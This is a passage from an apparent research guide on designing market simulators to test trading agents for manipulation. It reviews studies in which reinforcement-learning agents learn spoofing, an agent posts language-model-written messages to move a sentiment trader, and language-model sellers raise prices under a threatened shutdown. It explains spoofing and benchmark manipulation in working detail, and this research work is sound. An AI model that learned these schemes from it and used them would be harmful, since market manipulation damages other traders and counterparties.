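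A builder can check for such problems before training an agent. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) works in order of difficulty, first ruling out profit from buying and selling at the same instant, then profit from any longer round trip, and then transaction-triggered manipulation. If a proof is too difficult, a numerical search over round trips with the noise switched off can at least find the obvious failures, including plans that buy slowly and sell fast. In an interactive simulator, which has no formula to search, a scripted agent can try the same plans in paired runs.

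Passing these checks rules out only profits from the trader's own price impact. The proof by Donier and colleagues assumes that the large order doesn't change anyone else's behaviour, so it doesn't cover spoofing or a pump-and-dump that attracts followers. The working paper *Optimal attacks* shows that a market can satisfy the condition of Huberman and Stanzl and still permit profitable round trips when some traders have to follow rules based on the price. If a fund in the simulator must sell whenever the price closes below 9.50, for example, a manipulator can sell until the price closes at 9.49, wait for the fund to sell, and buy back at 9.30. Her own trades would have lost money without the fund's forced sale.

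## Choosing the mix of background traders

All background traders follow rules, like the fund that must sell below 9.50, and those rules determine which kinds of manipulation can work. Spoofing works only if some traders read the order book. Unless a pump-and-dump profits from price impact alone, it requires traders who follow prices or messages.

### What each type of trader responds to

| Background trader | Responds to | Effect on manipulation |
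|---|---|---|
| Zero-intelligence | Its own valuation, sometimes the best price | Spoof orders can't mislead it directly |
| Heuristic belief learning | Accepted and rejected orders | Makes spoofing possible |
| Value | Gap between price and estimated value | Trades against a pump |
| Momentum | Recent price changes | Makes a pump-and-dump possible |
| Order-book imbalance | Quantities waiting on each side | Makes spoofing possible |
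| Market maker | Current price and volatility | Softens price impact, but may follow a pump |

A zero-intelligence trader bids what one more share is worth to it, minus a random margin. If the share is worth 10.15 and the margin is 0.08, it bids 10.07. Wang and colleagues also let it accept the best offer at once if that offer gives it a large enough fraction of its margin. With a fraction of 80%, it would accept an offer at 10.08, which gives it 0.07 of its 0.08 margin. Spoof orders can't mislead it, but it may trade at a distorted price once they have misled other traders.

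A heuristic belief learning trader looks back over the orders of the last few trades and estimates how likely each price is to succeed. For a purchase at price $P$ the estimate is

$$f(P) = \frac{A(P)}{A(P) + R(P)},$$

where $A(P)$ counts the bids at or below $P$ that traded, plus all offers to sell at or below $P$, and $R(P)$ counts the rejected bids at or above $P$. The trader multiplies this probability by its gain at that price and picks the price with the highest result. A bid counts as fully rejected after waiting 200 time steps, the average time between a trader's visits, and as partly rejected before that.

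Suppose a share is worth 10.15 to such a trader. It has counted 8 successes and 2 failures for bids of 10.00, and 9 successes and 1 failure for bids of 10.03. The expected gains are 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.120 and 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, so it bids 10.00. A spoofer then places an order for 200 shares at 10.01. If every share counts as one bid, after ten time steps the order counts as 10 failed bids. The count for 10.00 becomes 8 successes and 12 failures, which lowers the expected gain to 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060. The figures for 10.03 stay the same because the spoofer's bid was lower, so the trader bids 10.03, although it has learned nothing about the asset.

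Value traders buy when the price is below their estimate of fundamental value and sell when it is above. They therefore sell during a pump, which holds the price down if they trade often enough. In *Impact of False Information from Spoofing Strategies*, Li and Yang simulated a market where value traders traded too rarely to do this. It had 200 value traders, 200 momentum traders and 100 zero-intelligence traders, and the momentum traders placed orders three times as often as the value traders. A spoofer's buy orders drove the price from a fundamental value of 300 to the spoofer's target of 500. The momentum traders made money during the rise and lost money when it reversed, while the value traders did the opposite.

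These momentum traders also read the order book. Each buys when the following score is positive and sells when it is negative:

$$J = c \times (\text{average recent price change}) + d \times I + \text{noise}.$$

When more shares are waiting to buy than to sell, $I$ is the ratio of the two quantities, minus one, minus a threshold, and it cannot fall below zero. When more are waiting to sell, $I$ is calculated the same way but made negative. At the midpoints of the paper's parameter ranges, an $I$ of 1 has as much weight as an average price rise of about 14 per time step, or nearly 5% of fundamental value. So the traders respond mostly to the book, despite their name. They also count every waiting order equally, however far it is from the best price. The spoofer placed its buy orders 30% below the best bid, where they would almost never trade, and still moved the price by two thirds. Few real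 traders would treat an order that far away as a sign of demand. This finding depends on a detail of the formula, and it might disappear if orders further from the best price counted for less.

Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) instructs language models in this role to place buy orders slightly below the current price and sell orders slightly above it, further apart when the market is volatile. A market maker refills the order book after a large purchase, which reduces the price impact. But because its quotes follow the current price, it can also help a manipulator. If it quotes 9.99 and 10.01 and someone pushes the price from 10.00 to 10.05, it raises its bid to 10.04, where the manipulator can sell. A market maker that centred its quotes on its own estimate of fundamental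 value, say 10.00, would still bid 9.99.

### Letting profits decide the mix

Spoofing will work in a market that a researcher fills with gullible traders, but a critic can object that such traders would soon stop reading the order book. Wang and colleagues addressed this by letting the background traders choose their strategies based on what they earn.

They offered eleven strategies. Seven were zero-intelligence strategies with different margins, and four were heuristic belief learning strategies that remember between two and eight trades. The aim was to find an equilibrium, a mix in which no trader could earn more by switching. The procedure, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, runs roughly as follows:

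1. Simulate a market in which every trader uses the same strategy, and average the traders' surplus over 20,000 runs.
2. Let one trader switch to another strategy and simulate again. If it earns more, add the new strategy to the set under study.
3. Simulate the combinations of strategies in this set and calculate an equilibrium among them.
4. Test this equilibrium against each strategy outside the set. If a trader could gain by switching to one of them, reject the equilibrium, add that strategy and return to step 3.
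5. Stop when at least one equilibrium has passed every test and all other candidates have failed.

Suppose half the traders are belief learners, who learn from the order book, and they earn 660 while zero-intelligence traders earn 650 (these numbers are invented). A zero-intelligence trader will then switch to learning. If the advantage shrinks as more traders learn and disappears when 70% do, then 70% of traders are belief learners in equilibrium.

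Twenty-eight traders choosing among eleven strategies can form about 473 million combinations, far too many to simulate. Wang and colleagues therefore approximated the market with a four-player game, which has only 1,001 combinations. To estimate what one player earns when the other three use strategies A, B and C, they simulated one trader with the first player's strategy and nine traders with each of the others. The approximation works well if a trader's earnings change smoothly with the number of others who use each strategy.

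They did this for nine environments, which combined three sizes of random shock to fundamental value with three levels of noise in the traders' private information. Each environment had a version with 28 traders and one with 65. Without a spoofer, at least some traders learned from the book in all but two of these 18 markets. Both exceptions had 28 traders, large shocks, and low or medium noise. Learning was most common in markets with many traders, small shocks and noisy private information.

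The researchers then removed the learning strategies and recalculated the equilibria. Total surplus was generally lower, and prices were further from fundamental value. Traders thus have good reason to read the order book, and the market benefits when they do, even though doing so makes them vulnerable to spoofing.

### Adding a spoofer to the equilibrium

The spoofer arrived at step 1,000 of 10,000 and kept an order for 200 shares just below the best bid. On average, the buy side held only 12 orders in the smaller markets and 30 in the larger ones. The spoofer's order could never trade, because background traders sold one share at a time and the spoofer replaced its order instantly whenever the best bid changed. The experiment therefore leaves out the main risk of spoofing, which is that the spoofer's order gets filled.

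In 20,000 paired runs for each equilibrium with belief learners, the spoofer raised prices in every environment. In the smaller markets the rise was at most about 40, on a price level of 100,000. The rise tended to grow when most traders were belief learners, because their higher bids confirmed each other's beliefs, and it faded when most were zero-intelligence traders, who kept trading at their old prices.

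The journal version by Wang and colleagues reports which traders lost surplus as a result. In markets with 28 traders, belief learners together lost 184 on average, while zero-intelligence traders gained 19. With 65 traders, the loss was 238 and the gain 40. The net loss is about 0.9% of the largest possible surplus in the smaller markets and 0.5% in the larger ones.

The researchers measured profit by having the manipulator buy a share below the long-run mean of fundamental value, wait 1,000 steps with or without spoofing, and sell above the mean. Spoofing raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger ones. The increase was statistically significant everywhere, but most of the profit came from knowing the mean. Reporting only the total of 206.1 would overstate the profit from spoofing about fiftyfold.

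Wang and colleagues found that the extra profit from manipulation was almost the same in small and large markets, even though prices rose more in the small ones. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much clearer effect of liquidity when they tested two new spoofing strategies against an older one. In liquid markets, spoofing was substantially less profitable, did less harm to other traders, and made money in a very different way. The manipulator in the Wang study traded a single share on a fixed schedule, so their experiments could easily have missed such differences. A test in one market with one spoofing strategy is therefore a poor guide to markets with more or less liquidity.

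Finally, Wang and colleagues repeated the equilibrium procedure with the spoofer present. In the invented example above, spoofing lowers what belief learners earn at every mix, so the two types might now earn the same when 50% learn instead of 70%. In the real results, too, fewer traders generally learned from the book, but some still did in most environments. Total surplus was usually lower than without the spoofer, though the effect was ambiguous in two of the larger markets with very noisy information. Markets with belief learners still generally had a higher surplus than markets without them.

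This is good evidence that spoofing doesn't depend on traders who would be better off ignoring the book. But the traders could choose only from eleven strategies, and none treated a suspicious order differently from an ordinary one. The paper proposes learners that would, for example by ignoring orders at the price levels where spoofers usually place them. If such a strategy earned more, the equilibrium would change. The spoofer also followed one fixed plan, so it couldn't adapt to the new mix.

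The exchange can also limit what traders learn. In further simulations, Wang and colleagues hid the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the book. This greatly reduced both the price rise and the spoofer's gain, which confirms that the spoof works through what other traders can see. Belief learning remained competitive with one or two hidden levels but could decline sharply with four, especially when fundamental value changed a lot. A simulator that shows traders less of the book than a real exchange does may therefore understate the effect of spoofing, both because the spoof is weaker and because fewer traders read the book.

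### Ten imbalance traders among a thousand

Byrd fixed the mix in advance, with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and 10 fast imbalance traders. He first tested his hand-written spoofer over 1,160 simulated days, including 200 in its honest mode. The imbalance traders lost money to it, and larger spoof orders increased their losses, up to a limit. The other traders gained a little.

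Byrd then replaced the spoofer with an agent that used Q-learning, which builds a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation. The agent could buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the market, refresh that order, cancel it, sell its shares or do nothing. Its reward was the profit from each completed sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It trained for ten days and traded for another ten, and Byrd repeated this ten times. A restricted version could only buy at once, sell or do nothing.

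The table gives average daily profit per trader in dollars. The fastest imbalance trader has its own column.

| Agent under test | Agent | Other nine imbalance traders | Fastest imbalance trader | Value traders | Zero-intelligence traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted learner | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Learner, orders of 1,000 | 100,450 | −293,520 | 20,455 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
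| Learner, orders of 2,500 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

The learner with the full set of actions earned more than a hundred times as much as the restricted one, and for most order sizes it also beat Byrd's hand-written spoofing rules. A detector trained on Byrd's first spoofer gave the full learner's trading an average score of 0.755, where 1 means certain spoofing. The fixed spoofing rule scored 0.842 and the restricted learner almost zero.

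The detector used only two features: whether an action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buy or sell side. A high score therefore shows that the agent's trading resembled the scripted spoofing, but doesn't show what its orders were for. The jump in profit at the imbalance traders' expense is better evidence of the orders' purpose. Retraining the agent without imbalance traders would have tested this directly, but Byrd did not do so.

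Multiplying each average by the number of traders gives each group's total gain or loss. With orders of 2,500, the ten imbalance traders together lost about 7 million dollars a day. The spoofing agent received less than 1% of that, and the zero-intelligence traders received about three quarters. So a manipulator's profit can be a very poor measure of the harm the manipulator causes.

Byrd suggests that the slower traders gained because the imbalance traders could no longer exploit them, but his own figures don't fit this well. Against the restricted learner, nine of the ten imbalance traders were already losing money, and the ten together lost nearly 14,000 dollars a day. Investors may accept a trading loss because they want the shares for other reasons, but a high-frequency firm has no such reason. In an equilibrium like that of Wang and colleagues, most of these traders would probably have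 changed strategy before any spoofer arrived, and all of them would have done so afterwards. The experiment shows clearly that a profit-seeking agent can put together a spoof from ordinary actions, but its dollar amounts depend on ten traders who keep the same strategy however much they lose.

Byrd also used the detector to steer agents away from spoofing during training. The better one scored only 0.043 and still earned 21,871 dollars a day, more than forty times as much as the restricted learner. But each of the nine slower imbalance traders lost about 84,000 dollars a day to it. The agent may have found an honest way to profit from them, or a form of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognize, which Byrd acknowledges the method can't prevent.

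*Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) analyses a model of the order book whose results apply to any learning algorithm, not only Q-learning. In the model, the manipulator places orders on both sides of the book but wants to trade on only one. The manipulation arises only from the sequence of its actions, so an algorithm can learn it without anyone intending it. Cartea and colleagues conclude that conditions on Nasdaq favour such learning. The choice of algorithm therefore matters less than the choice of background traders, because no algorithm can profit from a misleading order that nobody reacts to.

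### Traders who believe what they read

A pump-and-dump often relies on messages as well as trades. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement learning agent two controls. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other set the mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, of a social-media post that a language model wrote about the share. The agent's reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and it was not told what either control did.

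The rest of the market consisted of recorded Nasdaq orders and one sentiment trader. About once a minute, this trader sampled recent posts, used another language model to label each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing mood. It had no way to detect misleading posts.

Byrd ran 180 trials without the agent's posts and 180 with them, across eight stocks and one fund. The posts raised the agent's average profit by 50%, from about 533 to 803 dollars a day. The average loss of the sentiment trader, the supposed victim, grew by 14%, but this was less than 3 dollars, from 17.30 to 19.75. Almost all of the agent's extra 270 dollars must therefore have come from trades against the recorded orders, which couldn't respond to anything.

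The improvement may also be partly due to chance. Profits varied so much between trials that the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, if we treat the trials as independent. Comparing the same days with and without posts might give a more precise estimate, but the paper reports no significance test. Byrd also evaluated the agent on the same hour of trading it had trained on.

Even with firmer numbers, the direction of the result would follow from the sentiment trader's rule. That trader buys after positive posts, so an agent trying to raise the price should post positive messages. If the rule were reversed, the agent would presumably learn to post negative ones. The experiment can show that an agent finds and uses a control whose purpose nobody explained to it, but not how strongly real investors respond to such posts, because Byrd chose that response himself.

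He proposes replacing the sentiment trader with one that learns when to trust the feed, which might show how much manipulation it takes before traders ignore the feed. In this market, such a trader might stop trusting it quite early. The sentiment trader made about 11 dollars a day without the learning agent in the market, but lost money when the agent was trading, even if the agent posted nothing.

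### Language models as background traders

Language models can read an order book, a price history and a news feed together, so they might react more like people than a fixed formula does. Lopez-Lira's results give this idea some support. He gave copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of roles such as value investor, momentum trader and market maker, then varied the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times fundamental value while keeping everything else the same. Value investors bought below fundamental value and sold above it, and momentum traders paid more attention to recent price changes. The traders kept to their roles even when this lost them money.

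Lopez-Lira then let eight of the models trade a share worth 28, which is its expected dividend of 1.40 divided by an interest rate of 5%. When the price started at 14, it rose towards 28 within 15 rounds. When it started at 56, it stayed far above 28. Lopez-Lira concludes that under these conditions the models correct a low price better than a high one. But two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic about the price, none were told to be pessimistic, and none could sell borrowed shares. This setup could produce the same asymmetry with traders of any kind, and adding two pessimists would be an easy way to test whether the mix is responsible.

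Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, assigned no roles and told each model to maximize its profit. They copied an experiment in which human traders are known to produce bubbles. Participants trade a share for 30 rounds and can calculate from the instructions that it is worth 14 throughout. They ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 markets of human traders.

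Prices in the markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o typically differed from the share's value of 14 by less than 1. The least accurate model, GPT-3.5, was off by about 5. The average price in the human markets was typically off by about 21, more than the share was worth. Three of the models produced something like a bubble, but it was much smaller than in the human markets. When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each model into the same market, two of three runs stayed close to 14 and one produced a modest bubble. They conclude that researchers should not use markets of language models to imitate human ones.

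All six models are now old, and they differ so much that it is risky to assume current models would behave like any of them. The two papers also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lopez-Lira shows that a language model can play a role, while Henning and colleagues show that, without a role, the better models behave much like value traders. A researcher who fills a simulator with language models and assigns them roles therefore gets the reactions described in the prompt, which are still written into the market, but in English instead of a formula. Without roles, the better models form a population that resists a pump-and-dump far better than the human participants probably would.

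Neither paper put a manipulator in the market, so neither shows whether manipulation fools language-model traders. In the markets of Henning and colleagues, everyone submitted orders at the same time in each round, so no one could display a fake order and then withdraw it. Copies of one model may also react alike. Lopez-Lira warns that this could destabilize markets, and Henning and colleagues found less variety in the models' strategies than in those of humans. In a manipulation test, one misleading order might fool every trader or none, depending on the model.

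Researchers can check this before running a full simulation by using Lopez-Lira's method of changing one market variable at a time. They can show each trader the same book many times, with and without a large order behind the best bid, and record how often its decision changes. This measures how easily a spoof would mislead the background traders.

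## Setting how supply and demand respond to price

Unlike a spoofer, a trader who raises the price with real purchases doesn't have to mislead anyone, but she has to buy from everyone who decides to sell as the price rises. Her cost depends on elasticity, which is how strongly the quantity traders want to buy or sell responds to price. A simulator's builder can easily set elasticity without noticing, because it follows from the valuations and position limits given to the background traders and may not appear as a setting of its own.

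### From valuations to a schedule

Suppose 100 background traders own one share each, and the lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly between $10.00 and $11.00. Ten of them will sell at $10.10, and twenty will sell at $10.20. The quantity offered at each price is called the supply schedule, and it rises by 100 shares per dollar in this example. If the traders' lowest prices were spread evenly between $10.00 and $20.00 instead, it would rise by only 10 shares per dollar.

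Demand falls as the price rises because some buyers drop out. Anyone who wants to hold the price up has to buy the extra shares that owners sell, plus the shares that those buyers no longer take. In the rest of this section, $k$ is this total per dollar of price increase.

Two common simplifications make $k$ zero over a wide range of prices. One gives traders a fixed quantity that they must buy or sell at any price, and the other gives them identical valuations. If all 100 owners value their share at 10.00, they all want to sell as soon as the price is above 10.00, so a further rise to 15.00 does not increase the number of shares for sale.

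In models like that of Wang and colleagues, $k$ depends mainly on how widely the private values are spread. Shearer and colleagues let each of ten background traders own or owe up to ten units, and drew 20 private values for each trader from a normal distribution. For $N$ traders who start without holdings, a position limit of $q$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the schedule near the usual price has a slope of roughly

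$$k \approx \frac{2qN}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

With their standard deviation of about 2,236, this gives $k = 0.036$. The price level is 100,000, and the ten traders together want to hold one unit less for every 28 points the price rises. Doubling the standard deviation would halve $k$.

### When the schedule determines the price

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses a design from the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments, in which people traded an imaginary good and each knew only their own limit price. Eleven buyers have limits from 0.75 to 3.25 in steps of 0.25, eleven sellers have the same limits, and each can trade one unit per round. The competitive equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand, is 2.00, where six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade. At 2.30 seven sellers face four buyers, so three sellers have a reason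 to ask for less. In Smith's experiment, the average price started at 1.80 and reached 2.03 by the fifth round.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much a market's efficiency depends on its traders' skill. They replaced people with zero-intelligence traders, whose only rule was never to trade at a loss. These markets achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as markets of human traders. Without the rule, efficiency fell and prices no longer settled. Most of the efficiency therefore came from the traders' assigned valuations and the ban on losses rather than from skill.

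Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero Is Not Enough*, showed that whether random traders come close to the equilibrium price depends on the shape of the supply and demand schedules. They do on average if the schedules are near mirror images, as in Smith's design above. But if every seller has a cost of 80 and there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to 80. A random seller always asks for more than 80 and doesn't lower its price when others ask for less, so the average price stays above the equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten gave their traders a simple rule for adjusting their profit margins to recent orders, and prices then approached the equilibrium in lopsided markets too.

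So one should expect a price above the competitive level in a lopsided market of zero-intelligence traders, even without manipulation. A paired run is therefore a better baseline than the price at which the supply and demand schedules cross.

### What it costs to move a price

Suppose a manipulator holds a contract that pays her $H$ dollars for each dollar by which a reference price rises. To raise the price by $\Delta$ she has to buy $k\Delta$ units. The price rises gradually while she buys, so she pays on average $\Delta/2$ too much for each. If the units are later worth their original price, she loses $k\Delta^2/2$ on them, and her profit is

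$$H\Delta - \frac{k\Delta^2}{2}.$$

This is largest when $\Delta = H/k$, where it equals $H^2/(2k)$. For a contract with $H = 100$:

| Units sold per dollar of price rise ($k$) | Best price rise | Units bought | Gain on the contract | Loss on the units | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

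She buys 100 units in every row, so only the market's response differs. If a paper reports that its agent raised a benchmark by ten dollars, most of that increase may be due to the value of $k$.

As $k$ approaches zero, the profit given by the formula grows without limit, and only the simulator's price limits cap it. If the price starts at 100 and the simulator rejects orders above 200, the most she can gain is 100 × 100 = 10,000. A higher price limit would allow a higher profit, but we would learn nothing about the agent from either figure.

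Momentum traders make this worse because they buy when the price rises, which reduces $k$. If value traders sell 1,000 units for each dollar the price rises and momentum traders buy 990, the manipulator has to absorb only 10, and her profit is 500 instead of the 5 she would make without momentum traders. If momentum traders buy 900 units, her profit is 50. A modest error in the mix of traders can therefore change the result tenfold when $k$ is a small difference between two large numbers.

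The example also depends on what happens to the units afterwards. If she could sell each one back for what she paid, moving the price would cost her nothing, however elastic the schedule. If she has to sell them below their original price, moving the price costs her more than the table shows. A builder therefore has to check how the simulator values leftover holdings, as well as how steep the schedules are.

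### A benchmark manipulator in an order book

Shearer and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a manipulator whose contract gains or loses 40 for each point the benchmark moves. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the session. The manipulator trades like a zero-intelligence trader, except that it shifts all its prices by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its contract. It could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 points. The researchers used the same kind of equilibrium search as Wang and colleagues, with at least 50,000 runs for each combination of strategies, and the manipulator chose 2,500 in every market setting. So, as in the formula, there was a best amount of manipulation, beyond which trading losses grew faster than the gain on the contract.

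The background traders profited from the manipulation because the manipulator bought from them at too high a price or sold to them at too low a price. Shearer and colleagues point out that these traders have no reason to avoid the manipulator. The total surplus from trading still fell, since some units ended up with traders who valued them less. Most of the harm fell on whoever held the other side of the contract, and the simulation doesn't include those people. An experimenter who measured harm by the background traders' surplus, which works for spoofing, would have concluded that this manipulation benefited everyone.

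Shearer and Rauterberg later added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning. They again found that the traders in the market gained as a group while the surplus from the market itself fell.

The 2019 experiment covers three settings, which differ in the size of the shocks to fundamental value and in how accurately traders observe that value. The spread of private values and the size of the contract are the same in all three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that benchmark manipulation can be profitable under different information conditions, but it does not show how the best shift depends on elasticity. Repeating it with half and double the standard deviation of private values would be an easy way to find out.

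### When extra units are worth less to the manipulator

In the worked example, each additional unit is worth the same to the manipulator. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2018) instead models an auction that sets the benchmark, where each additional unit is worth less than the last to everyone, including the manipulator. Her purchases then leave her worse off even apart from the price, because she ends up with more than she wants.

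How much a trader manipulates depends on her capacity share, which is the slope of her demand schedule divided by the slope of the whole market's demand schedule. If her share is 10%, she buys about one extra unit for every ten units covered by her contracts. In a market with many traders of similar size, every trader's share is small, so manipulation stays small even if there are far more contracts than units of the underlying asset.

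The simple formula puts the desired purchase of the manipulator in Shearer and colleagues' experiment at 40 units, four times its position limit. But the manipulator also has declining private values. If these are spread like those of the ten background traders, its capacity share is about 1/11, and Zhang's rule suggests fewer than four extra units. A builder who leaves out the manipulator's private values, perhaps because it is "only there to manipulate", makes it much more aggressive without changing the rest of the market.

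Zhang also estimated capacity shares for real markets, using the positions of large traders that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission publishes. The largest trader's share ranged from about a tenth to a third. With a share of about a tenth, contracts could cover about ten times the volume of the underlying asset before manipulation distorted the benchmark much. With a share of about a third, manipulation could be a concern even if the two volumes were similar.

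The predicted effect of manipulation differs more between Zhang's two detailed cases. For the London gold price, which dealers set in an auction twice a day, he used actual bids. Even if the participants held contracts on five to ten times the gold traded in the auction, manipulation would add only about 4–15% to the variance of price changes between auctions. For the VIX, an index of stock-market volatility calculated from option prices, the model predicts that manipulation adds about 22 times as much variance as true changes in volatility do. Some of those options hardly trade except on the days when the index settles contracts. His alternative formula for the index cuts the variance from manipulation by a factor of 140 and keeps 68.8% of the sensitivity to true changes. These are predictions about what traders have an incentive to do, not measurements of what they did, but they suggest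 that an agent's test results on one benchmark may not generalize to another.

### Noise trading and collusion

A group of traders can also distort a market by trading less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who receive information about an asset's value and learn to trade on it through Q-learning. When they all trade aggressively, they move the price against each other, so each earns more if they all trade less, as in a cartel.

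In the standard model of markets with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, the market maker sees only the total of all orders and moves the price in proportion to it. When much of that total is random, the market maker learns less from it about the asset's value and so moves the price less. For a speculator, more noise therefore has much the same effect as a higher $k$.

Goldstein reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the algorithms colluded when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. At low noise, they learned that aggressive trading pushes the price past a threshold, after which the others also trade aggressively, so holding back is more profitable. At high noise, they colluded because of a flaw in learning. Aggressive orders that are profitable on average sometimes lose money by chance, and the algorithms stopped placing such orders too early. A test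 at a single noise level could therefore show sophisticated collusion, crude collusion or none, depending on the level.

The market in this research also contains long-term investors who are insensitive to information. They may still respond to price, since an investor who never reads the news may buy more when a share gets cheaper. This response is elasticity in the ordinary sense, and it would be well worth varying, but Goldstein's comparison varies only the noise.

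*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested the explanation directly with paired runs. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for one period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. When noise trading was as variable as the asset's value, Q-learners had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading. Yet the rival didn't react to the deviation, and deviating was profitable, which fits the flaw in learning that Goldstein describes. With a tenth of the noise, the rival responded, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. This only partly supports Goldstein's explanation of collusion at low noise, but Tran and Yu's market has no long-term investors, so the test isn't an exact replication.

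They also show how noise can mislead an experimenter who looks only at outcomes. Their index is 0 for competitive trading and 1 for a cartel. Take two traders who always order one unit for each unit by which the asset's value differs from its average, whatever the market is like. If $s$ is the amount of noise relative to the variability of the asset's value, their index is

$$4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}}{s}\right).$$

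At $s = 1$ the index is −1.66, far more aggressive than competition. At $s = 2$ it is 1.17, slightly more restrained than a cartel, even though the traders did the same thing in both markets. Traders who play an equilibrium, collusive or not, would adjust their orders and keep the same index at every noise level, so an index that moves points to a fixed habit. A small language model that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning developed such a habit. It learned to order an amount equal to the value, and at $s = 2$ it earned as much as a cartel would, although neither trader punished the other.

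Goldstein also describes newer work with algorithms that can plan ahead. After a rise in the asset's value, they push the price up further, then sell at the expense of momentum traders. He argues that such experiments raise few doubts about whether their results carry over to real markets, because the algorithms don't know they are in an experiment. That may be true of the algorithms, but the researchers also chose the momentum traders, who lower $k$. His paper gives no results for markets with fewer of them.

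### Language models in double auctions

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in a market without supply and demand schedules. Five sellers and five buyers trade metal for 30 rounds. Every seller values a lot at 80 dollars, every buyer values it at 100, and each can trade one lot per round. The paper treats 90 dollars as the competitive price and higher prices as a sign of collusion.

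At any price between 80 and 100, five lots are for sale and five buyers each want one. Supply and demand are therefore balanced across the whole range, and 90 is only its midpoint, no more competitive than 83 or 97. With GPT-4.1 in all roles, the average trade price was 90.52 when sellers could message each other and 87.71 when they couldn't. It rose to 96.26 when a message from the chief executive threatened to shut the sellers down if their profit margins were too low. These differences are evidence about bargaining, and the effect of the threat is large, but all three prices are consistent with competition in this market.

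The sellers earned 451 dollars in total with messages and 613 without, although they charged less without them. Dividing these totals by the average profit per lot suggests that roughly 43 of 150 possible lots changed hands with messages and 79 without. Every buyer would have gained from trading at these prices, so the missing trades were due to the two sides failing to agree, not to the schedules. A sixth seller would have made the test much more informative. One seller would be left over in each round and competition would push the price towards 80, so a stable price of 90 would be hard to explain without some kind of restraint among the sellers.

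Struski and colleagues used Smith's schedules, which do single out a price. They ran ten markets for each of three models. By the fifth and last round, the averages were:

| Traders | Trades | Price | Typical distance from 2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | 2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
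| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the equilibrium. The models mostly improved on the best offer by one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed before it traded. Each round ended after 300 turns, often before all the profitable trades had been made, so longer rounds might have helped. Still, Gode and Sunder's random programs, which never hold out for a better price, missed far less of the available profit than two of the most capable models of early 2026, though they traded in different markets.

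Struski and colleagues argue that a high price is weak evidence of collusion if language models don't reach the competitive price on their own. GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above 2.00 in all five rounds, although its traders couldn't communicate. Small price cuts, which Agrawal and colleagues read as a possible signal to cooperate, were also common.

The same habit matters for a manipulation test. When the price rises, traders who hold out for the last cent may sell far fewer units before the round ends than their valuations imply. The $k$ that a manipulator faces is then lower than the one calculated from valuations, and manipulation is cheaper. An experimenter can measure the actual $k$ by having a scripted buyer hold the price at several levels and counting how many units it has to buy at each.

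### Elasticities from real markets

Published estimates would be a convenient alternative source for $k$. The best-known recent ones come from *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, where Gabaix and Koijen (2021) propose the inelastic markets hypothesis. They estimate that when investors move one dollar from bonds into shares, the total value of the stock market rises by about five dollars. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.2, meaning that investors as a group reduce their holdings by only 0.2% when prices rise by 1%. Demand is this inelastic partly because many funds have to keep a fairly fixed proportion of their money in stocks. Demand for individual shares is more elastic, at around 1, because an investor who finds one company too expensive can buy another.

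The estimate for the whole market is controversial. It relies on separating demand changes specific to certain large investors from news that affects everyone, and critics doubt that the separation is complete. If some common news remains, prices will seem to respond to purchases when both are responding to the news. Another objection is that there may be no single elasticity to estimate, because investors respond differently to price changes they expect to last than to those they expect to reverse.

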